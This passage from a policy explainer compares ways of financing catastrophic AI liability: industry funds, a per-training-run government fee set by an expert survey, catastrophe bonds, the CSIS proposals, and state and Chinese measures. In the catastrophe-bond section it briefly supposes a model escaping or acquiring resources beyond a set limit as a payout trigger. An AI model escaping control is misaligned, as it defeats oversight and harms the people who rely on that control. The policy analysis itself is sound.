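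The industry might struggle to pay its contribution. Five frontier developers would each owe $4 billion towards a $20 billion fund, compared with $130 million per nuclear reactor. They would owe it just after a disaster that might have driven away their customers and ruined their share prices. A fund that developers filled in advance would be safer, but they would have to set the money aside now.

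### A government fee for each training run

If a disaster would bankrupt a developer or kill everyone, the developer can pay for it only in advance. In the 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee whenever they trained a model above a certain size. In return, the government would cover their liability for disasters that private insurers could not cover.

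For the model in the earlier example, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion, or about 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The developer would face the same expected charge as with a $100 billion punitive award, but the fee wouldn't depend on a smaller accident happening first, and the developer would be much more likely to be able to pay it.

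Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. To estimate it, Trout proposes surveying experts, including AI developers, on how likely each kind of disaster is, and having a government agency estimate how much each would cost.

To encourage honest answers, the agency would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

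bonus = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

If 40% of experts say the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but experts predicted on average that only 20% would say so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than the rest predict. The method works only if most of the others are honest too.

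Developers would still save money by understating the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

Experts can still be wrong even if the survey rewards them for honesty. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups may have been honest, but a fee based on the experts' estimate would be about eight times as high as one based on the superforecasters'.

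The fee might also do little to reward careful developers. Trout criticises the old American charge for nuclear indemnity because it depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Two developers who trained equally large models would pay the same, even if one had much better safeguards. To reward the more careful one, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need enough information to tell them apart.

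Trout would use the revenue to fund safety research that could lower everyone's fee. The government would add more money to projects that several developers supported:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula rewards research that benefits many companies, but developers could abuse it by agreeing to support each other's projects.

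### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money for disaster losses in advance. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and more recently for cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly sum. If a defined event, called the trigger, occurred before the bond expired, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it all back when the bond expired.

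The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average, and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal presents this as a starting point for a market that could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. But the first bonds would provide no more cover than the insurance that Trout thinks a few large insurers might already sell, and they would cost more.

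Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because every dollar of cover needs a dollar set aside, which can't also back other policies. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time as their bonds. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but that costs money too.

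The choice of trigger affects how quickly victims get paid and what investors need to know:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay damages | Matches the developer's legal responsibility | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as a model gaining access to resources above a set amount | Pays quickly | The event may not match the harm |
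| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Avoids arguments over whose model was at fault | A careful developer's bond may pay for a careless rival's accident |

Investors in an earthquake bond can rely on official measurements that neither they nor the insurer control. If an AI bond paid out whenever a model escaped, the best evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Investors would need public risk data and outside audits to set a price, and someone independent to confirm the escape. The proposal would also adjust each developer's yearly payment according to a public safety index, which doesn't exist yet.

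Supporters hope that the bond market would reveal the price of AI risk. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because developers know much more than investors and someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the danger. The AI Frontiers article suggests that a lack of buyers at a plausible price could mean the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger. Like other market prices, a bond price would leave out the risk of extinction.

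### The designs side by side

| Design | Who pays | What sets the price | Information needed | Largest loss it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | The developer, after a smaller accident | A jury's estimate of the uninsurable risk | Internal tests and records, obtained in a lawsuit | Any loss on paper, if the developer can pay the award | There may be no smaller accident |
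| Mandate with a mutual | Developers, every year | The mutual's inspections and risk models | Confidential access to systems and staff | About $2 billion per developer | Rivals must trust a shared insurer |
| Nuclear-style layers | The developer through premiums, then the industry, then perhaps taxpayers | Inspections for the premium and a legal formula for the industry's share | Confidential access, plus a clear legal definition of an AI disaster | Tens of billions, or more if the government pays | A low cap subsidises rich developers |
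| Government fee | Developers, for each training run | A survey of experts | Enough for experts to judge each developer's risk | Any loss on paper, including extinction | Honest experts may be wrong |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from the developer | The bond market | Public risk data, outside audits and a trigger that others can verify | $350 million to $500 million at first | High cost for little extra cover |

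### The CSIS proposals

In his September 2026 CSIS report, Gregory Allen proposes starting with data and leaving the government guarantee until later. He mainly worries that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it, but his four proposals would also affect developers.

Allen first proposes a national database of AI incidents, run by the standards agency NIST. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, with some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers already report tens of thousands of near misses a year under a similar arrangement. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and keep those reports out of lawsuits and public-records requests. This protection should make companies more candid, but victims would lose a possible source of evidence.

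Allen also wants state insurance regulators to form a working group with federal agencies. It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Regulators could do this without a new law. The map would help because each state sees only its own insurers' requests and nobody has a national picture.

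The government's guarantee would follow the nuclear model, with private insurers and the industry paying before taxpayers. Allen wants Congress to prepare the guarantee now but set its size only after the database has produced some loss data. The law would define in advance what counts as an AI disaster and who decides that one has occurred, to avoid a dispute like Merck's with its insurers over NotPetya. Allen argues that if the private market copes on its own, the guarantee will never pay out and so will cost nothing, but this overlooks the moral hazard the guarantee would create.

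The last proposal is for governments to license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they check against, so that insurers could rely on their findings. The non-profit Fathom, which developed this idea, paid for the report. Allen rejects Weil's comparison of verifiers to credit-rating agencies, because verifiers would need a public licence and, under the Connecticut and Ohio bills, their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but the developer would still choose the verifier and pay its fee.

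The database seems the most useful of the four. It would be cheap, and insurers would need its data whichever design a government chose. But it would mostly record common failures, and even a very good record of chatbots approving false invoices would be little help in estimating the chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

### What legislatures and insurers have done

Legislatures have acted on verification but apparently not on the larger financial designs. Connecticut has approved its pilot for licensed verifiers, which starts in July 2027, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Ohio's version, which would make it much harder to sue a verified company, was still in committee in early August. The enacted laws on AI developers and users in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, deal with safety, transparency and Virginia's study, and none appears to require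 catastrophe insurance.

Some proposals would strengthen liability without ensuring that developers can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislators, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not pass this liability to their customers by contract. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, which would help if one was bankrupt. But the bill has no insurance requirement and no punitive damages for smaller accidents, so the risk of a disaster that cost more than all the responsible developers could pay would still be only partly priced.

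The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the bill passed, a mutual would have few claims to pay and little reason to inspect its members.

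China has gone further in using the state to expand AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national reserve system to support insurance in AI and other priority industries, with pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong. A large state-controlled insurer already covers some claims over AI-generated content, such as copyright infringement. CSIS describes the policy as a way to speed up AI adoption, and the cover it reports is for ordinary business losses rather than catastrophes.

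In the West, AIUC called a mutual for frontier developers a promising solution in its July 2026 plan. Staff from the insurers QBE and Generali and from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the plan's contributors. Neither the insurers nor the developers appear to have set up such a mutual.
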